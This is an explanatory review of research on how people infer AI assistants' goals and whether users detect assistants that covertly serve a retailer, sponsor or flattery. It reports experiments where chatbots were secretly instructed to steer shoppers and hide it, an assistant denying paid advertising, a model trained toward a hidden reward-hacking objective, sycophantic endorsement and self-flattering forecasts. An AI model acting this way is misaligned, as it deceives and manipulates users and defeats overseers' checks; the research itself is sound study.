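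Rane and colleagues gave 100 people a version of this problem. Participants watched four simulated walkers each cross three mazes containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and some easily missed shortcuts. They then judged whether each walker knew about the shortcuts and which goal it preferred. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but reached it only once, because reaching it in the other two mazes required a shortcut. Seventy percent of participants correctly inferred that this walker preferred pink, and at least 98% identified the preferred goal in each of the other three cases.

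The researchers also tested two computer models. One inferred only the walker's preference, and in the hardest case it gave the wrong answer with high confidence. The other also accounted for what the walker understood, and it gave the right answer in that case. Its answers also correlated more closely with people's (0.970 against 0.757), though these figures come from only four cases.

The study shows that considering what an agent understands can improve inferences about its goals, and that most people can do this. It doesn't show how often people do this unprompted, because the instructions explained that walkers might overlook the shortcuts, and participants had to answer a question about this each time.

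Shoppers can also mistake an assistant's lack of information for bias. A shop's assistant may never mention a rival's vacuum cleaner because it can search only that shop's stock. A shopper who suspects bias could describe the rival's machine and ask again. If that machine is clearly better and the assistant only lacked information, its recommendation should change. If it still recommends the house brand, her suspicion becomes more reasonable.

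### Testing whether people understand an agent's reward

Before chatbots became common, researchers studied whether people could understand the rewards of game-playing agents and robots. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which an agent repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its friends. The agent estimated the future score from each possible attack as a sum of six parts:

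expected score = Σ expected score of each type, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones

The 124 participants had no background in AI. One group saw these six parts as "reward bars", and another saw saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

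Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group. The reward bars seemed particularly useful for understanding the agent's objective. Of the 46 people who said that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars.

The bars also showed that the agent expected penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking enemies. This was hard to see in its behaviour, and the eight participants who noticed it had all seen the bars. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random, and its estimates still allowed for such accidents.

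Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and in three of those decisions the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while control participants could use simple rules, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined. Someone can therefore know what an agent is trying to achieve without knowing what it will do, so researchers need to measure the objective gap and the behaviour gap separately.

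Sanneman and Shah studied how to explain a reward and how to test whether people have understood it. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), they proposed an experiment to compare kinds of explanation, partly because a person who can see what a robot has wrong about their wishes can teach it more efficiently.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people understood a reward less well, and found it more work, when it had more features. Stating the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards. Giving an abstraction of the reward was the next best approach, and it also reduced the workload when the reward was complex. For a shop's assistant, a direct statement might give the exact weight of price, suction, noise, profit and a dozen other features. An abstraction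 might group them into "good for the customer" and "good for the shop".

Either explanation would be hard to give honestly for most chatbots. The researchers in these studies knew what made up their agents' rewards, whereas *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the reward function that developers learn from human feedback as opaque. Researchers can try to estimate a language model's values from its choices, but this gives them an estimate rather than a list that someone wrote down.

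### Does a language assistant have a goal to infer?

Inverse planning assumes that an agent has a goal and acts sensibly to achieve it. Philosophers disagree about what having a goal requires. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes Daniel Dennett's view that a system has goals and beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming it has them. Jerry Fodor held that goals and beliefs must also be real representations inside the system that cause its actions. An assistant could therefore have goals by Dennett's standard without having the internal representations that Fodor required.

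In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider instability potentially the most serious objection to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a model could have goals even though its behaviour seems inconsistent. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that a model has the goal of winning when it plays chess but no goals involving chess when it writes poetry in another conversation. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain behaviour that only looks inconsistent. They find the evidence inconclusive and call for more research into how stable models' behaviour is.

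The idea of a separate agent in each conversation fits the shop's assistant. The retailer's instruction is present in every conversation, so the assistant may consistently favour the house brand even if the underlying model has no lasting goal. The shopper can then learn something useful about this assistant, but she shouldn't assume that another shop's assistant will have the same aim just because it uses the same model.

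Even if an assistant has a goal, people may be bad at inferring it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants unattended food, so we can infer from its behaviour whether it believes the food is there. But we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two could explain the same answer.

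People may also be wrong about how a model would pursue a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a task where they chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either kept using a single solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved alike. An observer who expects a model to act like a person may therefore get P(actions | goal) wrong, even with the right goal in mind.

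Asking the assistant about its motives doesn't solve the problem, because training and instructions shape its reply too. Suppose the shopper asks, "Are you trying to sell me the house brand?" An assistant that serves her might say no 98% of the time, and one that serves the retailer might say no 95% of the time. If she initially thought there was a 10% chance that it served the retailer, a denial would lower that only to 9.7%. An admission would raise it only to about 22%, because a sycophantic assistant may agree with a false accusation.

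We can often compare what people say with what they do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a purely conversational model has no clear distinction between the two. If it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement to treat as its real belief. If an assistant can place orders or edit files, observers can also compare its statements with those actions.

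A model's stated preferences may also differ from what it works to obtain. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between measured preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, though not the latest frontier ones. A user who expects a chatbot to act on its stated likes and dislikes could therefore be mistaken.

Goal inference can still be useful for assistants, whether or not they have minds. The shopper's suspicion is useful if it helps her predict that the assistant will recommend a worse machine when the shop earns more on it. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with the wrong objective may still be helpful because helpfulness serves that objective. Researchers can test for this by creating cases where the customer's interests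 conflict with the retailer's, and by running the same assistant with and without the retailer's instruction.

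## How can an assistant's actual policy be established?

Running an assistant with and without the retailer's instruction shows what that instruction changes, but researchers outside the company usually can't do this, and no one can test every question a customer might ask. Researchers therefore draw on several kinds of evidence: what developers publish, how the assistant behaves in tests, what its choices imply and how it describes itself. In experiments, they can also give an assistant an aim they choose.

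### What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI directly and publicly described ChatGPT's objective in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it doesn't aim to hold users' attention, and that it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

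Return visits are an ambiguous sign, because people may also come back to a chatbot that flatters them. In the same post, OpenAI said that an update earlier in the year had made the model too agreeable, and that it had withdrawn the update and changed how it used feedback. A company can therefore be sincere about its aims and still train a model that serves them badly. The post also doesn't specify what the training reward is or whether return visits affect it.

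OpenAI's specification is the Model Spec, and the latest revision listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) is dated 18 August 2026. The section "No other objectives", added to the Model Spec in September 2025, concerns whom the model serves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this section as a commitment about the company's intentions, which are to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

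OpenAI also promises never to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through hidden instructions. That promise covers the products OpenAI runs itself, so it doesn't cover the retailer's assistant used by the woman buying a vacuum cleaner. The Model Spec treats objectivity as a default that explicit instructions can override.

OpenAI says the Model Spec is both a description of how its models behave and a target for them, usually written for models up to three months in the future. OpenAI gives four reasons why models depart from the spec. Training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, like the game-playing agent that only seemed to be pursuing the coin.

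Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the equivalent document for Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and, in *Claude's Constitution*, calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match this vision, and promises to be open about the differences, for example in system cards, its published reports on its models. Some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a user would also need to know which model is answering.

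### How closely models follow their specifications

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. The share of compliant responses was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the test.

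A score of 87% doesn't mean users will get a compliant response 87% of the time. Guo and Wolfe didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise, and they warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Grading the same response five times makes the grade more reliable but doesn't show how often the model would respond that way.

A compliant response may also surprise the user. In one test, the developer instructs the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three romantic ones to choose from. The compliant response is one haiku, but a user who can't see the instructions would probably predict three. There could therefore be a behaviour gap even if the model follows its specification perfectly.

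*SpecEval* (2025) reports an audit of how closely 16 models from six developers adhere to behavior specifications. The audit used 2,360 prompts and AI judges. Anthropic's models adhered most closely, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Claude's constitution.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a test designed to provoke failures. The researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and had an AI auditor pressure models in multi-turn conversations. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates aren't comparable with the 84%, which is an average adherence score on a different set of prompts.

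Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and how they ensure this. Such reports would help researchers who study a developer's own chatbot, but for the retailer's assistant they would cover only the underlying model.

### Measuring behaviour directly

Researchers who measure an assistant's behaviour with repeated questions should test the product that customers use. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory and custom instructions. Testing only the underlying model would miss the retailer's instruction.

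The measurements also need dates, because developers keep changing their products. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time on two settings. It also shortened the time on a third setting by accident, and restored it on 4 February. In March, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A user who had learned to expect teasers would then have made worse predictions, even though her mental model had not changed.

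Repeated runs can miss rare behaviour. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of giving none in 300. In a million such conversations, it would give about 10,000 dangerous answers.

A larger problem is the number of situations. Blandfort and Pawar point out that tests cover only a small fraction of the settings in which people use a model, and that long tasks involving tools or several parties are especially expensive to test. To check whether results carry over to similar situations, they had a model write new scenarios from descriptions of the original ones, then measured behaviour in those.

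The correlation with the original rates averaged only 0.14, and was no better (0.11) when the model writing the scenarios could see the original questions. The exception was a set of tests of harmful actions by AI agents, where the correlation was 0.56 even though the model could not see the original questions. Some of the new scenarios may have been poor substitutes, but these results give researchers little reason to assume that an assistant that is fair about vacuum cleaners will be fair about mattresses.

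Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Blandfort and Pawar's controls couldn't detect this. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the model of that name, objects to drawing general conclusions about alignment from tests of mundane use. It argues that developers who mean "better on the evals" should say that. A measured behaviour gap likewise describes only the situations tested.

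### Inferring values and beliefs from choices

Researchers can also work back from a model's choices to the values or beliefs behind them, much as people do when they infer one another's goals. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, the researchers used a theory of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. Models read about someone who has to comment on a friend's cake, having privately given it between one and five stars, and picked one of eight remarks. The theory scores each remark:

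utility = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information is how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, and kindness is how good it makes the friend feel. Impression is how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. In the theory, speakers usually choose remarks with higher utility, so researchers can estimate the three weights from many choices. People who want to be both informative and kind about a one-star cake tend to say something indirect, such as "not amazing".

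The researchers also told models which goal to adopt, which gives a partial check on the method. Models told to be informative put a high weight on information, as expected. Telling models to make the friend feel good mainly raised the weight on impression, not kindness, and lowered the weight on information. The researchers associate this pattern with sycophancy. Someone who saw only the weights might not have guessed that the models had been told to make the friend feel good.

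The method also can't find a value that the theory leaves out. If a retailer told the assistant to praise its own cake mix, the analysis could describe the result only in terms of information, kindness and impression. The researchers acknowledge that these goals, which come from studies of people, may not be the ones that best describe language models. In a separate experiment with open models, the choice of base model seemed to affect the weights on these goals more than the feedback data did. Knowing what feedback a developer used would therefore not be enough to work out a model's values.

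*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number could explain many of a model's answers. Models read about 500 patients and answered 16 questions about each one's risk of chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for the probability of disease, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. The study did the same with Werewolf, a game in which players have hidden roles, and with forecasts of social science experiments.

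They used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief, z, that each patient had the disease, and then used z to predict the other answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(z/(1 − z))

P is the probability that the model answers yes, and the constants a and b depend on the question but not on the patient. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when ln(z/(1 − z)) equals −a/b. If a is 1.4 and b is 2, this happens when z is about 33%. That threshold would suit someone who considers a missed case twice as bad as an unnecessary test.

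For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. They also stayed accurate on subject areas and ways of framing a decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less consistent.

To help measure an assistant's objective, researchers could look for the probability above which it recommends a product. For example, they could ask a shop's assistant how likely each vacuum cleaner is to be the best for a customer, then see which ones it recommends. If it recommends house-brand machines above 30% but rival machines only above 60%, it favours the house brand, even if its probabilities are honest. If the retailer's instruction also distorts the probabilities, this comparison could miss the bias. Smolin and Wilder didn't test for hidden aims, and the yes-or-no decisions they studied were much simpler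 than a shopping conversation.

### Asking the model about itself

Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's stated probabilities were a fairly good measure of the beliefs that explained its decisions. Models' statements about their own tendencies are much less informative. Blandfort and Pawar compared such statements with measured behaviour in nine evaluations. These covered capability, demographic bias, sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), lying and misuse of tools under pressure, and harmful or rule-breaking actions by agents. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, and ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, which gave twelve entries in total.

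Blandfort and Pawar varied how much information the forecaster had and whom the question was about. The table shows the average correlation between each kind of forecast and a model's measured behaviour.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with its record in other situations | 0.19 |
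| A different model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. Models did about as well when asked about capable AI agents in general, as the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to distinguish from chance. Their answers about themselves also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general idea of how AI assistants behave but little special knowledge of themselves. They detected no improvement in the frontier models' self-knowledge.

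When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every exam subject. The average rate at which other models abandoned correct answers better predicted how Llama's actual rate differed between subjects, with a correlation of 0.37.

Self-knowledge matters most where models differ from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour was specific to it:

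model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.21. The share was about 0.04 for capability, because models largely find the same subjects hard, but as high as 0.97 for tests of whether agents follow a policy. In one of the policy tests, the other models' average correlated at −0.09 with a model's own behaviour. A retailer's private instruction also makes its assistant behave differently from others, so other shops' assistants may predict its recommendations poorly.

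Models' estimates were also more flattering for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they were given the exact questions. On capability, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than their planned findings. It is still a reason not to rely on an assistant's claim that it would never favour the house brand.

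Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, which makes the predictions out of date. Suppose a model gives way to pushback 40% of the time, and training teaches it to predict 40% but also lowers the real rate to 25%. Its prediction is then 15 percentage points too high. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training could improve the models' predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour. The improvements also didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours or to other forms of the question.

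Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not accurately describe how they reach the answer. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) cites evidence that hints researchers plant in a question can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, and that altering the reasoning often leaves the answer unchanged. The paper also cites studies showing that the written reasoning of larger or more capable models isn't necessarily more accurate in this respect.

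### Implanting a known objective

Researchers can rarely confirm a guess about a commercial assistant's objective. They can avoid this problem by giving an assistant an objective themselves. The simplest way is a hidden instruction, as in experiments where assistants promote sponsored products. Researchers can also train an assistant to have a particular objective.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a model about flaws in the networks that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores and not just a few habits.

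Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data worked out the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Ordinary users have no more access than the fourth team had.

Researchers also have to check that an implanted aim has affected the assistant's behaviour, because an instruction may have little effect. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* found that AI agents complied with the relevant legal standards 31% of the time on average. Compliance rose only to 44% when the agents were given the jurisdiction, the text of the law and examples of the exact breaches to avoid. If a retailer's instruction had as little effect, a shopper who predicted mostly neutral recommendations could be right, and it would be a mistake to mark her wrong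 because the instruction exists.

Aims that researchers implant in a model may also be easier to recognise than aims it picks up by accident. People who detect implanted aims in an experiment might therefore miss accidental ones in everyday use.

### What a well-informed observer could predict

Even with good measurements of an assistant's behaviour, researchers still need a standard for judging users' predictions. A noise ceiling is the score a perfect predictor would get. A trained forecaster's score is a more realistic standard because the forecaster has limited information.

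Levy and colleagues built forecasters from copies of two small reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. Each forecaster read a question along with the original model's reasoning and answer. One kind predicted how likely the model was to give the same answer if it ran again. The other predicted how much removing each part of the question would change the answer. To find the true values, the researchers ran the model ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version.

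They gave the same material to two much larger models, which had no special training for the task. The table shows rank correlations for predictions about Qwen, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

| Forecaster | Same answer again | Effect of removing a part |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The reasoning and answers therefore contained clues to Qwen's later behaviour that capable readers missed. Behaviour that seems erratic to a user may be partly predictable to an observer who has seen thousands of examples.

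A user who predicts in advance has less information, so a fairer comparison is a forecaster that sees only the question. For OLMo, such a forecaster had a correlation of 0.35 when predicting whether the answer would stay the same, compared with 0.57 for one that also saw the reasoning and answer. On those questions, a user who scored 0.30 would do nearly as well as a specialist with the same information.

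These forecasters set a standard only for the kinds of questions they trained on. When Levy and colleagues trained one on two datasets and tested it on a third, its correlations for repeating an answer ranged from 0.005 to 0.24 before further training. The datasets covered mathematics, factual claims and logic, so they don't show how predictable a shop's recommendations are.

### Which evidence suits which gap

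The best way to establish an assistant's policy when measuring a behaviour gap is to test the product people use repeatedly, in the same situations and over the same period as their predictions. The specification can help researchers choose situations to test, but it can't show how often the assistant behaves in a given way. Where models behave alike, the average behaviour of other models is a reasonable substitute for missing measurements, and a better one than the model's own account.

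For an objective gap, implanted objectives are best for testing whether people can recognise an aim at all, as long as researchers confirm that the implanted objective affects behaviour. Researchers can't use them to learn what a particular commercial assistant serves. To learn that, they need the cases described earlier, in which the possible aims conflict. Developers' statements can suggest which aims to compare. If the retailer's instruction makes the assistant recommend a clearly worse house-brand machine much more often, that is strong evidence that it serves the retailer, even if the assistant denies it and the developer intended otherwise.

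## Do users notice when an assistant serves another aim?

Experiments in which researchers give an assistant a second aim provide the cleanest measurement of the objective gap. The researchers know whom that aim serves, so they can check whether users' beliefs about it are correct.

Researchers still have to separate the effect of the assistant's aim from that of product quality. If the house-brand vacuum cleaner is the best in the shop, customers may choose it whether or not the assistant promotes it. One solution is to pick the promoted products at random, so that they are no better on average than the rest. If people then choose them more often than chance would predict, the promotion is the likely cause.

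### A shopping assistant with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that used this design with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it showed five books, one of them sponsored.

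There were five versions of the shop, with about 400 participants in each:

- In the search version, sponsored books came first on each page, without a label.
- In the placement version, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- In the persuasion version, hidden instructions told the model to steer people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to reveal this.
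- In the labelled version, the model had the same persuasive aim, but the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a label.
- In the concealed version, the instructions also told the model to be subtle and avoid raising suspicion.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
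| Placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

If participants had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of sponsored choices, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade people. The five models did not differ significantly.

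The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so labels may still have a worthwhile effect. The labelled and concealed versions ran about two weeks after the others, with new participants, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Even so, more than half of the people who knew, or should have known, about the promotion chose a sponsored book.

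### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then looked through all the books they had seen and marked the ones the assistant seemed to favour. Their detection score was the share of marked books that were sponsored. Someone who marked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who answered no scored zero.

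The average score therefore combines how many people noticed bias with how accurate those people were. In the persuasion version, 22.3% noticed bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they marked were sponsored, which gives an average score of 17.9%. The score was low mainly because most people reported nothing. Overlooking sponsored books doesn't lower the score, so someone who saw three and marked only one could still score 100%.

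Some people report bias when asked, even when there is little to notice. About 11% did so in the search and placement versions, but only 24% and 38% of the books they marked, respectively, were sponsored, compared with 20% by chance. Open persuasion raised the share reporting bias by 11.7 points over placement. Concealed persuasion raised it by only 4.0 points, which could be chance, but raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 13.8 points. A few participants did notice the concealed persuasion, since 68% of the books marked in that version were sponsored.

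The models' tactics help explain why so few people noticed. In the persuasion version, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. They added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones. Of the 11 tactics that Salvi and colleagues identified, these caveats were the most strongly associated with people choosing sponsored books. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the caveats changed people's minds. But a reader who hears that a novel starts slowly may take the caveat as a sign of honesty and trust the assistant more. To detect the bias, she would have to notice that the sponsored novel came with no such warning.

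A shop that relied on customer satisfaction would not have detected the problem either. Participants rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 with the persuasive chatbot and 3.85 with the search page, and were about equally confident in both cases that their book suited them.

These detection rates may not apply to other shops. All the books came from lists of popular titles, a poor choice had minor consequences, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they had no shared brand to serve as a clue. A retailer's assistant that always favours the house brand may be easier to catch, especially over several visits.

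### What changed after debriefing

Before they learned about the sponsorship, participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. In the persuasion version, 37.6% kept it. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 5.2 points in both the persuasion and concealed versions, by 5.0 points in the labelled version and by 3.2 points in the placement version. The fall of 1.2 points in the search version could be due to chance.

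Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. In the persuasion version, 26 participants switched from the book to the dollar and five switched the other way. But participants couldn't exchange the book for a different one, so the result doesn't show that they would have chosen the same book had they known about the sponsorship. The figures also include people whose book wasn't sponsored and who had less reason to change their minds.

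The fall in the labelled version is surprising because those participants already knew that the chatbot would promote some books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants learned more from the debriefing, which described the study as one of AI-driven manipulation, than from the labels. A label shows which book is sponsored, but not that the assistant has been disparaging the alternatives. The word "manipulation" may also have put some people off a book they would otherwise have happily read.

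### Advertisements in everyday answers

An older experiment shows that people can notice a promoted product without realising why it is there. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o for about half an hour, on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For about two thirds of them, the chatbot worked advertisements into its answers, based on the topic and a profile of the user built from the conversation. About half of this group also saw a "Sponsored" link beside answers that contained advertisements.

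Depending on the version, 67% to 88% of people who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but wrongly assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for references. The unlabelled GPT-4o chatbot with advertisements received higher ratings for credibility and helpfulness than the same model without them, though each group had only about 30 people.

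The "Sponsored" link did little to help. About half of the participants who had it (29 people) said they missed it, and at most four clicked on it. The paper's introduction says that 49.15% of participants "did not notice any ads", but this figure appears to refer to the 29 people who missed the link.

About 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the advertisements. One of them complained that it had at first denied being paid to advertise. A denial may reflect only the assistant's instructions, as with the shopper who asks whether an assistant is trying to sell her the house brand.

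Some participants recognised the advertising because it was unusual. One called it fairly obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". Nearly everyone in the study had used ChatGPT, so they could compare the study's chatbot with an ordinary one. This clue will become less useful if advertising in chatbots becomes normal. But Salvi and colleagues think people may detect promotion more often as they learn to expect it. Both could be right if users come to suspect chatbots of advertising in general but find it harder to tell which answers contain advertisements.

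### When the second aim is to please the user

An assistant can also acquire a second aim without an operator's instruction. For example, training on people's ratings can teach it to please them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

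The researchers then studied how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute and saw either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The researchers checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

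In the second experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to the other version. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports that a single interaction made people less willing to take responsibility.

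These ratings don't prove that participants misunderstood the chatbot's aim, since someone might realise that it flatters people and still think it gives good advice. But the results show why users' approval is a poor safeguard against sycophancy. Steering people towards sponsored books left their confidence in their choice about the same, whereas flattery improved their opinion of the assistant. Developers who train on that approval may make sycophancy worse.

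Sycophancy can also be hard to spot because part of the evidence is what the assistant leaves out. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user could check for sycophancy by starting a new conversation and describing the dispute from the other side. If the assistant now supports the other person, it may be agreeing with whoever asks.

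### Recognising manipulation in a side-by-side comparison

When people can compare an answer with a neutral one, they recognise some kinds of manipulation much more often than others. In the study by Shi and colleagues, participants saw a manipulative and a neutral answer in each of 11 scenarios, and an interviewer asked whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. In one scenario, a user asked which colour of light would help with falling asleep, and the manipulative answer included night lights and their prices along with the advice. Thirty-one of the 34 participants recognised this as manipulative. Only 17 recognised excessive flattery, and 19 recognised an answer padded to prolong the conversation.

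The share of participants who recognised the product promotion (91%) was far higher than the share who noticed bias in the bookshop (22.3%). Those in the promotion study were all under 30 and used chatbots regularly, and the promoted night lights had little to do with the question. Being able to compare answers probably also helped a great deal. One participant at first found it "heart-warming" when a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, but felt deceived after reading the more cautious alternative. Users of a real assistant rarely see the answer it would have given without its second aim.

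The study's overall recognition rate is uncertain because Shi and colleagues report both that participants recognised 82.9% of the manipulative responses and that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 (68%). The counts for individual scenarios are more informative.

Participants who recognised a response as manipulative still preferred it in 57 of 310 cases (18%). They did so in 8 of 25 cases for flattery but only 1 of 31 for product promotion. One participant described a chatbot's flattery as manipulation, "just not in a bad way". A user who recognises flattery and likes it has no objective gap, and telling them about it may not change what they do.

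### How users explain manipulation and whom they blame

In the same study, participants who saw a response as deliberately deceptive often held the company responsible, while those who saw it as normal more often blamed the model or the user. In the flattery scenario, six participants blamed the user, and one of them said users "just blindly trust" the model. Another thought that warnings about possible errors put the company in a "grey area".

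A larger survey also found that users most often blame the designers. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States about misleading answers they had received. The "banal deception" of the title means that a technology can mislead people through its design and how they interpret it, even if it has no intention to deceive. About 50% held the designers or creators responsible, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. Afterwards, 54% kept using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

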